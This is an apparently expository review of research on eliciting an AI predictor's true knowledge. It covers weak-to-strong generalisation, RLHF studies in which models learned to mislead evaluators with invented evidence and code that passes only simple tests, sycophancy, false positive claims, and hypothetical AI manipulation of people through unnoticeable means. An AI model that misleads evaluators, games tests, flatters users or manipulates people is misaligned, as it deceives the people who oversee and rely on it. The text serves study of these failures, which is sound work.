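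Of all the experiments on weak supervision, this one comes closest to Christiano's worry. The same students had shown on the original tasks that they could do better than the labels, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they copied the labels here. They learned to copy once copying was easy enough. But they only had to look up an answer in the question, which resembles a reporter finding out what its labeller is going to write. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about how readily a model would learn to reason from footage as a person does, since that takes much more than repeating one word.

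In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) use simple mathematical models to identify three ways a student can outperform its supervisor. In the first, the supervisor has fitted its own training data too closely, and a student with a stronger penalty on large coefficients corrects for this. In the second, the student's penalty suits the task better than the supervisor's does. In the third, the student learns the easy features of the task from its supervisor and gets the hard ones from its own pretraining.

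Only the third mechanism is much like eliciting a model's knowledge. A student can recover part of the gap through the first mechanism just by smoothing out noise in its supervisor's labels, so the share recovered doesn't measure honesty alone.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and leads to practical advice similar to that of the 2023 experiments. According to the paper, the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. Developers should also avoid training the student for too long, because the student will fit the supervisor's mistakes.

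*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) considers a developer who combines labels from several weak supervisors. In its mathematical model, if the supervisors' errors change direction but not size, the mix of supervisors that gives the most accurate labels stays the same, while the mix that gives the best student changes, because the student filters out some errors and inherits others. The vault's owners could therefore make their labels more accurate without improving the reporter, if the remaining errors are the ones it learns.

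### From easy questions to hard ones

The vault's owners hope to avoid wrong labels by training only on cases they understand. Burns and colleagues also ran small experiments on this approach, which they called easy-to-hard generalisation. They kept all the training labels correct and varied only how hard the training questions were.

Chess puzzles suit this kind of experiment because the website Lichess rates each one by how people fare against it. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, and tested them on all puzzles and on hard ones rated 2000 or more. Training on easy puzzles improved the models' performance overall, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the models did about as well as without this training, or slightly worse.

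The slight loss means that the models had an ability and used it less after training. This could be a form of human simulation. "Play the best move" and "play the move that a casual player would find" give the same answer on an easy puzzle, so correct labels can't separate them. The loss could also be a side effect of practising on one narrow kind of position. One could check whether the models' wrong moves on hard puzzles are the ones people make, but the experiment recorded only how often the models were right.

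Language questions have no such ratings, so the researchers made their own. They called a question easy if even small models answered it correctly after training. When they held the number of examples fixed and allowed harder questions into the training set, accuracy on the full test set generally went up. So training on easy questions alone works less well than training on a mixture, even if every label is right. Large models trained only on easy questions still often did well.

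In a second attempt, GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, and models were trained on the easiest 30% or 50%. Accuracy improved more steeply with model size than in the experiments with weak labels. Burns and colleagues call these results preliminary. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even when the extra text made them easier for small models. If the ratings were noisy, some hard questions would also have ended up in the easy set and made the models look better than they were.

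Christiano's grid leaves out a whole kind of knowledge, but none of these tests does, and none includes a case that would fool a careful labeller. They show that skill on easy questions partly carries over to harder ones of the same type. The faked camera feed is different because people find the question easy but get it wrong.

### Training for approval

Most chatbots learn partly from human ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, RLHF could teach a model to produce similar wrong answers.

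Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to measure this with real evaluators. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's general preferences among chatbot replies and one based on judgments of arguments in this task. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote short programs. Students tend to judge programs by trying them on a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

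They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 computing or engineering students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators approved of the models' outputs more often after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
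|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, even though those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and cited invented evidence that looked better, and its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs fooled people far less often.

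Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code behind these results and found a serious problem with the question task. The program had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens, leaving 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer, according to GPT-4o. The reward model was not given the passage. Chandna and colleagues argue that it is unsurprising that the model learned to be persuasive, because it couldn't learn to be right.

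They repeated the experiment with general preferences as the reward. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell a little. They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

A further test by Chandna and colleagues doesn't support their summary's claim that the missing text caused the whole effect. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Something else in the new set-up, perhaps the newer model, had already removed that part of the effect. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or test the other reward model.

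Wen's team replied in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They defended the cuts as common practice outside the richest laboratories. They wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because a person in a hurry can't check a long text either. That is true of many real evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. The 2024 paper didn't mention either restriction.

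The programming result has held up better, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

Neither task shows a model that had worked out the truth and withheld it. In the question task, the model usually had no way of knowing the answer, so it was persuading evaluators without knowing whether it was right. In the programming task, the model learned to write code that passes simple tests, and nobody established whether it represented the faults those tests missed. Both models' behaviour is closest to the policy Christiano called InstrumentalAnswer, which gives whatever answer scores best. Mismatched concepts played no part, because the models and their evaluators worked with the same stories and the same programming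 language.

### Shared misconceptions and agreement with the user

A model can also pick up human errors from its pretraining text, before anyone rates its answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, which some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

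The larger models did worse, which suggests that they were imitating what people write. If they had only lacked the facts, they should have done better than the smaller ones, as larger models do on most tasks. The results resemble human simulation, but most of the models tested, including GPT-3, had learned only to continue text in the most likely way, which is a different task from answering a question. The scores are also five years old, and developers have long since replaced the models tested.

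Models trained with RLHF show a different tendency called sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the research, including a set of human ratings collected by Anthropic in which people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs. This preference is a systematic label error in real training data. The review also reports that models in one study went along with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to rely on. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in the ratings biases the reward and then changes the model's behaviour.

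A sycophantic model needs information about the particular user's views and changes its answer to match them, whereas HumanAnswer would give every user the same answer, because it depends only on the footage and on how people in general interpret it. The experiment that put the supervisor's verdict into the question in effect trained the model to be sycophantic, and it shows how quickly a model learns to agree when the labels always reward agreement. Some of the reported behaviour may not amount to sycophancy, because a model that complies with an illogical request may be following instructions without having assessed whether they make sense.

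When a model gives a false answer, it is usually hard to tell whether it had the right one. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), researchers avoided this problem by telling an assistant whether a feature's status was positive, negative or unknown, then recording what it claimed. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b made a positive claim in 11.8% of cases where it had been told the status was negative, and in 20.9% of cases where the status was unknown. Both rates rose after RLHF, as did the rate when the status was positive, from 87.5% to 97.8%. This suggests that the model had learned to make positive claims whatever the facts.

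In the negative cases, the prompt stated the answer in plain English. This is good evidence that the model didn't make the false claim out of ignorance, and it means the model had nothing to translate. The model had learned to make a pleasing claim, but it wasn't reproducing a conclusion that a well-informed person would draw from the evidence, because anyone who read the prompt would have known the claim was false.

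### A student that learned without human labels

An experiment by Burns and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when supervisor and student acquire their concepts differently. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on labelled photographs. The students used features from two DINO models, which had learned from images alone. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to these features, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested it on another 10,000.

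| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Larger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The students improved on their supervisor although they had learned their features without human vocabulary. This counts against the idea that weak-to-strong generalisation works only because language models have read so much human text. However, the mismatch between the students' features and human categories was probably mild. A simple classifier trained on correct labels reached 74.9% accuracy with the larger model's features, so a simple translation into human categories worked for most photographs. The predictor that Christiano and colleagues worry about would need a much more complex translation.

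Burns's experiments varied how easy it was for the model to copy its supervisor, from impossible to trivial, and this made a very large difference. They never varied how hard it was to translate the model's concepts into ours. If training favours whichever is easier, harder translation should also push it towards copying, but that is still a prediction.

Christiano was concerned that truthful answers about French sentences are common in pretraining text while convincing nonsense about them is rare, which would give honesty an advantage that it wouldn't have on subjects no person understands. To get closer to the hard case, he proposed running the grid on a model that plays Go and also speaks English. Trainers would teach it to answer some kinds of question about its games, such as which stones are safe or what its opponent is likely to do, but not others, such as which of two shapes is stronger.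 The model would have learned about the game by playing it, and might represent the board using concepts that no player has a word for.

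## How far learned concepts differ from human ones, and whether a correct translation exists

The conclusions of a Go program or a vault's predictor may be easy or hard to translate, depending on how the model's concepts differ from ours. Its concepts might be finer or coarser than human ones, or might not line up with them at any level of detail. Christiano and colleagues worry most about the last case.

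### Finer, coarser and messier concepts

An AI that tracked only atoms would have finer concepts than people, who think in terms of solid objects. In one respect this is the easier kind of mismatch, because the AI's state contains all the information needed to translate it into a human one. Apart from borderline cases, an arrangement of atoms either includes a diamond on the pedestal or doesn't, so c, the map from the AI's states to human ones, only has to discard detail. Specifying c may still take many bits.

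Coarser concepts don't have this advantage. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants. As an invented example, suppose its state records that 30% of a town has heard a rumour, and someone asks whether Alice has. A vast number of human states fit that figure, differing in who has heard the rumour, so c has to return a distribution over them. The obvious choice gives Alice a 30% chance, but a reporter might refine this using what people generally believe about who gossips. Those beliefs belong to P, the human's expectations, so even a sincere attempt at translation could introduce human mistakes.

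In a messy mismatch, the AI's concepts are neither building blocks nor summaries of ours. A network might have one mechanism that responds to diamonds in bright light, another for diamonds seen from above, and a third that responds to both diamonds and ice cubes. A translation of "diamond" would be a long list of conditions with no common principle. Christiano and colleagues don't try to describe such a case in detail, but they worry that if language models became harder to understand as they improved, it would be increasingly unclear whether they were stating their own conclusions or predicting what a person would say.

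Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" to mean a restricted problem where the predictor has a probabilistic model that corresponds to the human one in some way, and the difficulty is finding the correspondence. Real predictors might also learn new things while running, or pursue goals of their own. In 2021 the researchers didn't know whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of what remained to be solved.

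### From ontological crises to pointers

Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* is the earliest account of the problem known to Christiano and colleagues. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a better world model that lacks the concepts its goals refer to. An agent that values solid objects, for example, needs some way to decide what to value once its model contains only atoms.

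De Blanc's proposed solution draws on bisimulation, a way of matching the states of two systems so that matched states produce the same outputs and lead to further matched states. Christiano and colleagues think it is open to the same kind of counterexample as their own methods, though they note that it wasn't meant to work in every case. Matching by outputs can fail in the vault example, where a concealed theft and a safe diamond may produce identical footage from then on. A procedure that compares only footage could therefore match the AI's state for the theft with the owner's state for the safe diamond.

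Later discussions of ontology identification, many of them from MIRI, often asked for a translation robust enough to judge actions that push the world into very unfamiliar states. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's world model, if any do. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as theirs. Wentworth considers it most of the difficulty of giving an AI the right objective, which is understandable if people's goals are about things like diamonds rather than footage of them.

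Work on "model splintering" starts from an easier position because it assumes a partial translation that already handles the clear cases. Its question is how to extend that translation as the model changes. Christiano and colleagues set that question aside and try to get the clear cases right.

### Human concepts inside trained networks

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers reviews experiments that looked for human concepts inside networks. In one, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell what was on each square, and the probes succeeded. When the researchers altered the activity so that a probe would read a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that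 suited the altered board. A probe can pick up patterns that play no part in a network's choices, but this second result shows that the network was using the information.

The Othello researchers knew which concepts to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can search for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. It is a second network that re-encodes each pattern of activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, and then reconstructs the original pattern. Researchers applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, with about 100 active at any time. Some of the 34 million corresponded to Rwanda, sadness or the scientist Rosalind Franklin. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept talking about the bridge.

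The match with human concepts was far from complete. According to Chalmers, just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Only slightly more than half of London's 32 boroughs had a feature of their own, and other bridges could activate the Golden Gate feature. The features that seemed uninterpretable might represent unfamiliar concepts, but they might also be by-products of the autoencoder or ordinary concepts that Claude failed to describe. A larger autoencoder might have found features for the missing boroughs.

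Another experiment suggests that a model can represent even a familiar fact differently from the way a person would. Researchers located the activity that led GPT-J, an early large language model, to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited the network so that it said Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. But when the researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers adds that the method treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately. A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions and in any language they spoke. The edited state supports only some of those inferences, so "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is only a rough translation of it.

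These experiments are good evidence that networks can represent some things in ways people can recognise. They are much weaker evidence about how much else networks represent, because a probe needs labelled examples and so can find only concepts that the researchers already have. Othello is also a convenient test because anyone can check what is on a square, and the language models had learned from human text. We can't tell from these results how a predictor would represent a camera fault that no person had ever described.

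### Interpretations that fit every label

Even if the predictor has a clear representation of the diamond, human labels may not be enough to identify it. In logic, an interpretation gives each word of a language something to refer to, which makes each sentence true or false. Training a reporter on human labels is like searching for an interpretation of the predictor's internal state under which the labels are true. The intended interpretation translates "diamond" as whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds, but other interpretations may fit the labels equally well.

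Some reporters match the training labels by luck. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter might detect a diamond by checking whether two nodes in the predictor have the same value. Suppose the predictor has 1,000 yes-or-no features, each behaving like an independent coin flip, and a reporter may read any one feature or its opposite, or check whether any two features agree or differ. That makes 1,001,000 possible rules. An irrelevant rule has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels in a set of 20, so we should expect roughly one such rule to do so. With 40 labels, the expected number falls below one in a million. Richer sets of rules would require more labels, but more data or a preference for simple rules can remove these coincidences.

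Other wrong interpretations match the labels systematically rather than by chance. If the vault is symmetrical and people ask only whether two things are on the same side, an interpretation that swaps left and right throughout will fit every answer. One question about which side something is on would rule it out. Few real situations are perfectly symmetrical, so varied questions can help. But an interpretation that translates "the diamond is on the pedestal" as "a person watching would think the diamond is on the pedestal" fits every correct label, however varied the questions.

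A reporter could also invent its interpretation as it answers. It would work out what a person would say, then construct a reading of the predictor's internal state that made that answer true. Being true under *some* interpretation is a weak requirement. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know general ways to construct one. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a network, because some consistent sets of sentences require infinitely many objects and a network has finitely many parts. But a finite list of yes-or-no answers is much easier to satisfy.

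This reporter would technically be translating, since each answer would be true according to its dictionary, but it would still answer "yes" when the feed was fake. Requiring it to use one short dictionary for every question would rule this out, but would still allow a fixed dictionary that translated "diamond" as "diamond on camera".

Christiano and colleagues expect the same trouble for people who try to read a network's internal state directly. They worry most about cases where a human concept is a very complicated function of that state, especially where specifying the function takes more information than specifying the predictor. A reporter could then easily invent the structure its evaluators hoped to find.

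A representation's origin might help settle what it refers to. The name "Neptune" refers to the planet partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and passed it on. In the same way, researchers could record when each feature appears during a network's training. If a feature developed just as the network began to see pictures of cats, that would be some evidence that its function was to detect cats. But in the vault's ordinary footage, diamonds and pictures of diamonds occur together, so a feature's history wouldn't show which of the two it tracked.

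### What would make one interpretation correct

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with people. In 1974 David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts alone. Chalmers poses the equivalent problem for AI, starting from the network's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, together with any relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of what a network computes, whereas Karl's interpreter could exist only in a thought experiment.

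Most theories go from such facts to what a state represents by considering the information the state carries, how the system uses it, or both. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which on some theories are the conditions in which the system learned. In the vault example, if training never included a good fake, a state that tracks the diamond correlates just as well with the picture of it, so the principle doesn't settle which of the two the state represents.

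Under the use principle, a state represents whatever the processing and behaviour that follow from it are directed at. This principle can distinguish a state that represents the diamond from one that represents only its picture. Suppose the predictor has to forecast what the camera will show tomorrow, after an engineer has removed the fake feed. If researchers change the state that represents the diamond's location, the forecast should change, but it should stay the same if they change the state that represents only today's fake picture, because only the diamond's location affects what the camera will show tomorrow.

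Chalmers says, however, that theories based on use often leave many interpretations open, and that theories based on information work less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Philosophers increasingly combine the two, but Chalmers thinks nobody is close to a complete theory and that it isn't obvious whether one is possible.

What a network represents may also depend on its surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued that "water" means H₂O when we say it but would mean something else on an otherwise identical planet whose rivers held a different liquid. By the same reasoning, two predictors with identical weights could represent different things if one had learned in a real vault and the other in a simulation. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter the relevant facts about the environment, or using descriptions that don't depend on those facts, such as "the clear liquid around here". The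 vault's owners would learn almost as much by asking about "the object we locked in here" as by asking about "the diamond".

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal representation in a language model is worth calling a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: what researchers read from the representation is mostly true on questions where they expect the model to know the answer.
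- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and they stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation in producing its output, so that corrupting it makes the model perform worse.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone is not enough. They tested probes that had detected true statements with over 80% accuracy on data with no negated sentences. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The earlier probes must have relied partly on something that coincided with truth in the original data.

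Coherence is easier to test because it doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's probabilities for the two should add up to one. But other properties are coherent too, such as being true in some imagined world. Herrmann and Levinstein also mention weak evidence against uniformity, from Marks and Tegmark's finding that language models seemed to represent truth differently for closely related statements, such as positive and negative ones about cities.

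We can apply the four standards to the vault by comparing two things the predictor might represent: where the diamond is and what a person watching the footage would conclude.

| Standard | Where the diamond is | What a viewer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, where people can check | High | High |
| Coherence | High | High, if the viewer reasons well |
| Uniformity | Possible | Possible |
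| Use | Helps to forecast footage | Helps only if the predictor has to forecast what people do |

Researchers can clearly distinguish a predictor's representation of the diamond's location from its representation of the viewer's conclusion only by how the predictor uses them. If the predictor also models people, both representations have a use, and researchers would need to look at what each one affects. The diamond's location affects what an engineer would find in the vault, while the viewer's conclusion affects what the viewer would say. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest that a neuron representing "a human thinks there is a diamond" might be identifiable from its relationships to other neurons.

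There is no general test of this kind yet. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody has a good overall account of how a language model turns beliefs into text. A model could use true beliefs equally well to inform people or to deceive them, and the resulting text would be quite different in each case.

### Questions with unambiguous answers

Christiano and colleagues don't think they need a theory of meaning to make progress, because they consider only clear cases. In a clear case, the question must be about something definite in the outside world whose effects people roughly understand, and the AI must understand how people use the relevant words, including to talk about imaginary situations. An answer can then be clearly wrong even if nobody can say in general what makes a translation right.

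In their example of differing concepts, an AI describes the world as fields that never stop changing, and a person asks whether a chair is the same one they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI may not represent anything that stays the same. It should still say yes, because in the person's model, being the same chair explains why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05.

If someone secretly swaps a chair for a lookalike, it is plainly wrong to say that the chair has been there all along and nothing has happened to it. It looks the same because someone chose the replacement to match. If they replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, people might disagree about whether it was still the same chair, but it would still be wrong to say that nothing had happened to it. The owners can therefore ask why the chair looks the same without deciding whether it is the same chair. Likewise,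 when they see a diamond on camera, they need to know whether one appears there because the diamond stayed in place or because someone arranged for it to appear.

This approach becomes less clear when the human concept is poor. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If flu spread at a party and ten guests fell ill, the researchers would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because those people use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, the same answer would be misleading. But the researchers wouldn't count a mistake about miasma against a training method, since the concept is too poorly defined to support clear answers.

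Their reply, which restricts the problem to clear cases, answers a sceptic who thinks there is never a fact about which translation is right. In a simple theft, "Is the diamond in the room?" has a right answer whatever the correct account of reference turns out to be. But the restriction doesn't help choose a reporter, because the wrong interpretations still fit the training labels. It also leaves the owners unprotected against an event they have no words to ask about, unless that event eventually affects something they can ask about.

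### Facts for which people have no concept

A correct translation can leave out something important. If people had no concept of bacteria, the translation c would drop everything the AI knew about which bacteria were living where. It would describe Alice only as "sick", and her illness would seem to take an unpredictable course.

In Christiano's more worrying example, an AI's plan includes building tiny machines that no person has a concept for. Translated into human terms, the plan seems to leave people in control, but the machines could easily overpower people, and computers made from the machines are steering events. An honest reporter might then report everything people knew how to ask about, even as people lost control of their future.

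He first expected this to be a severe problem but later tentatively concluded that it probably wasn't. In his view, events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we can understand. People can wait to judge the machines, as long as they stay safe and can think things through properly while their AI keeps their options open and later acts on what they decide. Eventually they will learn about the machines and can judge for themselves whether they are really in control.

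The machines could still interfere with people's thinking. But people have some idea, in their own terms, of what it means to think things through well, so Christiano argues that any harmful interference must show up in those terms. Suppose the machines slightly alter events in people's brains that everyone takes to be random, so that people gradually decide to make more paperclips. If the AI understands that the changes favour paperclips, people can learn that these events aren't random in the way they had assumed, even without knowing how the machines work.

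Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the AI's help. Suppose the machines affect a million such events, each of which seems like a fair coin flip, but the outcome that favours paperclips happens 51% of the time. If firing favours paperclips in half of the events and not firing favours them in the other half, neurons still fire about 50% of the time overall, and nothing looks odd. To see the bias, someone would need to know which outcome favoured paperclips in each event. They would then count about 510,000 of those outcomes, where chance would give 500,000, give or take about 500, so the bias would be unmistakable.

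The AI might not know about a long-term harm, because it might foresee only the next few weeks while the harm took decades to appear. Christiano replies that if an AI is causing such harm, or could prevent it, it must be doing some abstract reasoning about the long term, and people need honest answers based on that reasoning. If computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either understand why their calculations will have a given effect or simulate the calculations itself. People could then try to translate that understanding or simulation. He accepts that this may be very difficult but argues that the difficulty doesn't come from the mismatch in concepts. His argument also assumes that the people's AI is about as capable as any AI working against them.

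Christiano and colleagues concede in the ELK report that honest answers to narrow questions would not reveal every kind of manipulation. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain influence him to say 7. Christiano and colleagues would still accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no better one in their own terms. If Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine makes Bob say "Paris", it would be wrong to say that he answered because he had learned it at school. The report's method should catch the second case but not the first, so a manipulator could avoid detection by working entirely through events that people regard as random.

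They give the example of a person who sees a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen to promote paperclips. Five years later, the person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The person can't find anything wrong with how they reached this decision, and a reporter that answers only narrow questions can't tell them that the advertisement was responsible.

The proposed defence is to consider what the person would have decided after seeing other advertisements. Suppose 1,000 advertisements would have seemed equally harmless beforehand, and only one leads the person to spend their life making paperclips. The 999 versions of the person who saw the others would disapprove of that outcome, so the AI should give little weight to the one who approves. The AI doesn't have to explain how the advertisement works or even recognise it as manipulation.

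But an unusual outcome is not always a bad one. People can think clearly only in a narrow range of atmospheres, and most others might slowly drive them mad. Averaging over all possible atmospheres would then favour the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by giving more weight to conditions similar to those people have adapted to. They don't want to give special weight to whatever would happen by default, because another manipulator might already have influenced it.

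The averaging also requires the AI to estimate what would have happened if someone else had acted differently. This is fairly easy for the AI's own actions, since it already predicts the consequences of each, but much harder for the actions of an adversary whose options it can't list. Christiano and colleagues hope that the general reasoning an AI uses to anticipate an adversary could also answer these questions, but they think answering them may remain an open problem even if the AI answers every narrow question honestly.

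## Training methods meant to favour direct translation

If correct labels can't distinguish the two reporters, developers can try to distinguish them by how they work. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on complexity, which can fail once the dictionary grows too long, and several penalties on things a human simulator has to do and a direct translator doesn't. They assume perfect labels, so the penalty determines which reporter training produces.

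### Charging for computation

A human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole video, even to answer a single question. A direct translator may only need to look up the answer in what the predictor has already inferred. Developers could therefore favour direct translation by penalising the time a reporter takes to answer.

But direct translation can also be slow. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with ten trillion variables. If a question required the direct translator to read one in every million, it would have to read ten million. A human simulator that reached a person's conclusion in a million steps would be faster. If the simulator's running time stayed fixed while predictors grew, it would eventually always be faster.

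However, its running time may not stay fixed. Some inferences are extremely hard to make from footage alone. A larger predictor makes more of them in advance, and a direct translator can reuse the results. The penalty could then keep favouring the direct translator however large the predictor became.

Whether the method favours direct translation depends on the training cases. The owners choose cases that people can understand, so the inferences in them may be easy, and a human simulator can then match every label with little computation. Adding difficult cases doesn't automatically help. An encrypted message, for example, may defeat both the human simulator and the direct translator, which gives neither an advantage. The developers need cases that the predictor has solved but that take a lot of computation to solve from the footage, with no shortcut that takes less computation than honest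 translation. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they consider this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

### Charging for late information

The predictor computes its forecast of the video last. It is suspicious if a reporter needs that forecast to locate the diamond, because the predictor must already have computed what happened to the diamond. Developers could penalise the reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads.

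A reporter could avoid this penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and recomputing the rest itself, so the penalty must also count the reporter's own computation. In one version of the method, the reporter receives only the inputs and the random numbers from which the predictor builds its forecast. It must compute everything else it needs, and a single time penalty applies to all of that computation.

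This seems to work in the story of the fake screen that rips after the robber has gone. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The human simulator can't answer until it also has a prediction of whether the screen will rip in view of the camera.

The counterexample is a more careful robber. He first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Suppose the predictor works through these events minute by minute:

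| Reporter | What it waits for | When it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human simulator | The finished video | Minute 10 |
| Direct translator | Whether the robber takes the diamond | Minute 6 |
| Human simulator with a shortcut | Whether a viewer could come to doubt that the diamond is safe | Minute 2 |

The third reporter stops as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. It answers "yes" in minute 2, four minutes before the predictor has worked out whether there will be a theft. If arguments about what people will believe ever save time on the training cases, the penalty favours a reporter that uses them. When each further step of the predictor takes a lot of computation, searching for such arguments can be worthwhile even if the search rarely succeeds.

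This reporter may still need direct translation for cases where its shortcuts fail. Christiano and colleagues suggest recovering it through imitative generalisation. People, with AI help, would find the rules and data that score best under the penalty, then keep the translation and discard the shortcuts. This works only if the penalties are strong enough that the best-scoring reporter has to learn direct translation, which the researchers thought plausible but less likely than not.

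### Penalising reporters that fit any predictor

A human simulator only has to find the forecast video inside the predictor. If developers replaced the predictor with one that worked differently but stored its videos in the same format, the human simulator's answers would still make sense. A direct translator depends on many more details of the predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a check that would be meaningless in another predictor.

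Developers could therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it gives plausible answers, because a detailed dictionary also provides information about the predictor. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to specify, but only eight predictors would give sensible answers with a particular reporter. Once we have the reporter, three more bits identify the predictor, a saving of 997 bits. A human simulator that works with 2^900 of the possible predictors saves only 100 bits.

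Nobody can count all these predictors, so the proposed algorithm searches for a simpler one that also gives plausible answers when paired with the reporter. The easier it is to find one, the higher the penalty. Judging plausibility has to include checking how probable events are in different circumstances. Otherwise, the search could return a predictor that always predicted with certainty that nothing interesting would happen.

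A human simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the predictor. Before answering, it would check a random part of the predictor against the description and output nonsense if they differed. It would then work with only that predictor, and the check would take very little time. The question is how many bits the description would take to store.

This matters when the predictor is large enough, as in the earlier dictionary example, where the human model took 120,000 bits and the long dictionary 200,000. If the predictor takes a million bits, a human simulator that memorises it needs 1,120,000 in total. A direct translator and its predictor could together need as few as a million, if everything in the dictionary also helped to specify the predictor. But if the predictor takes only 50,000 bits, the human simulator needs 170,000 and the direct translator still needs at least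 200,000.

A predictor can be simple to describe and still have a huge number of variables. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, however large the grid. A predictor of the real world would also need a description of its starting conditions, including all the information it has about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the question completely settled, but they doubt that this makes the method work, because a human simulator provides as much information about the people in the predictor as a direct translator does.

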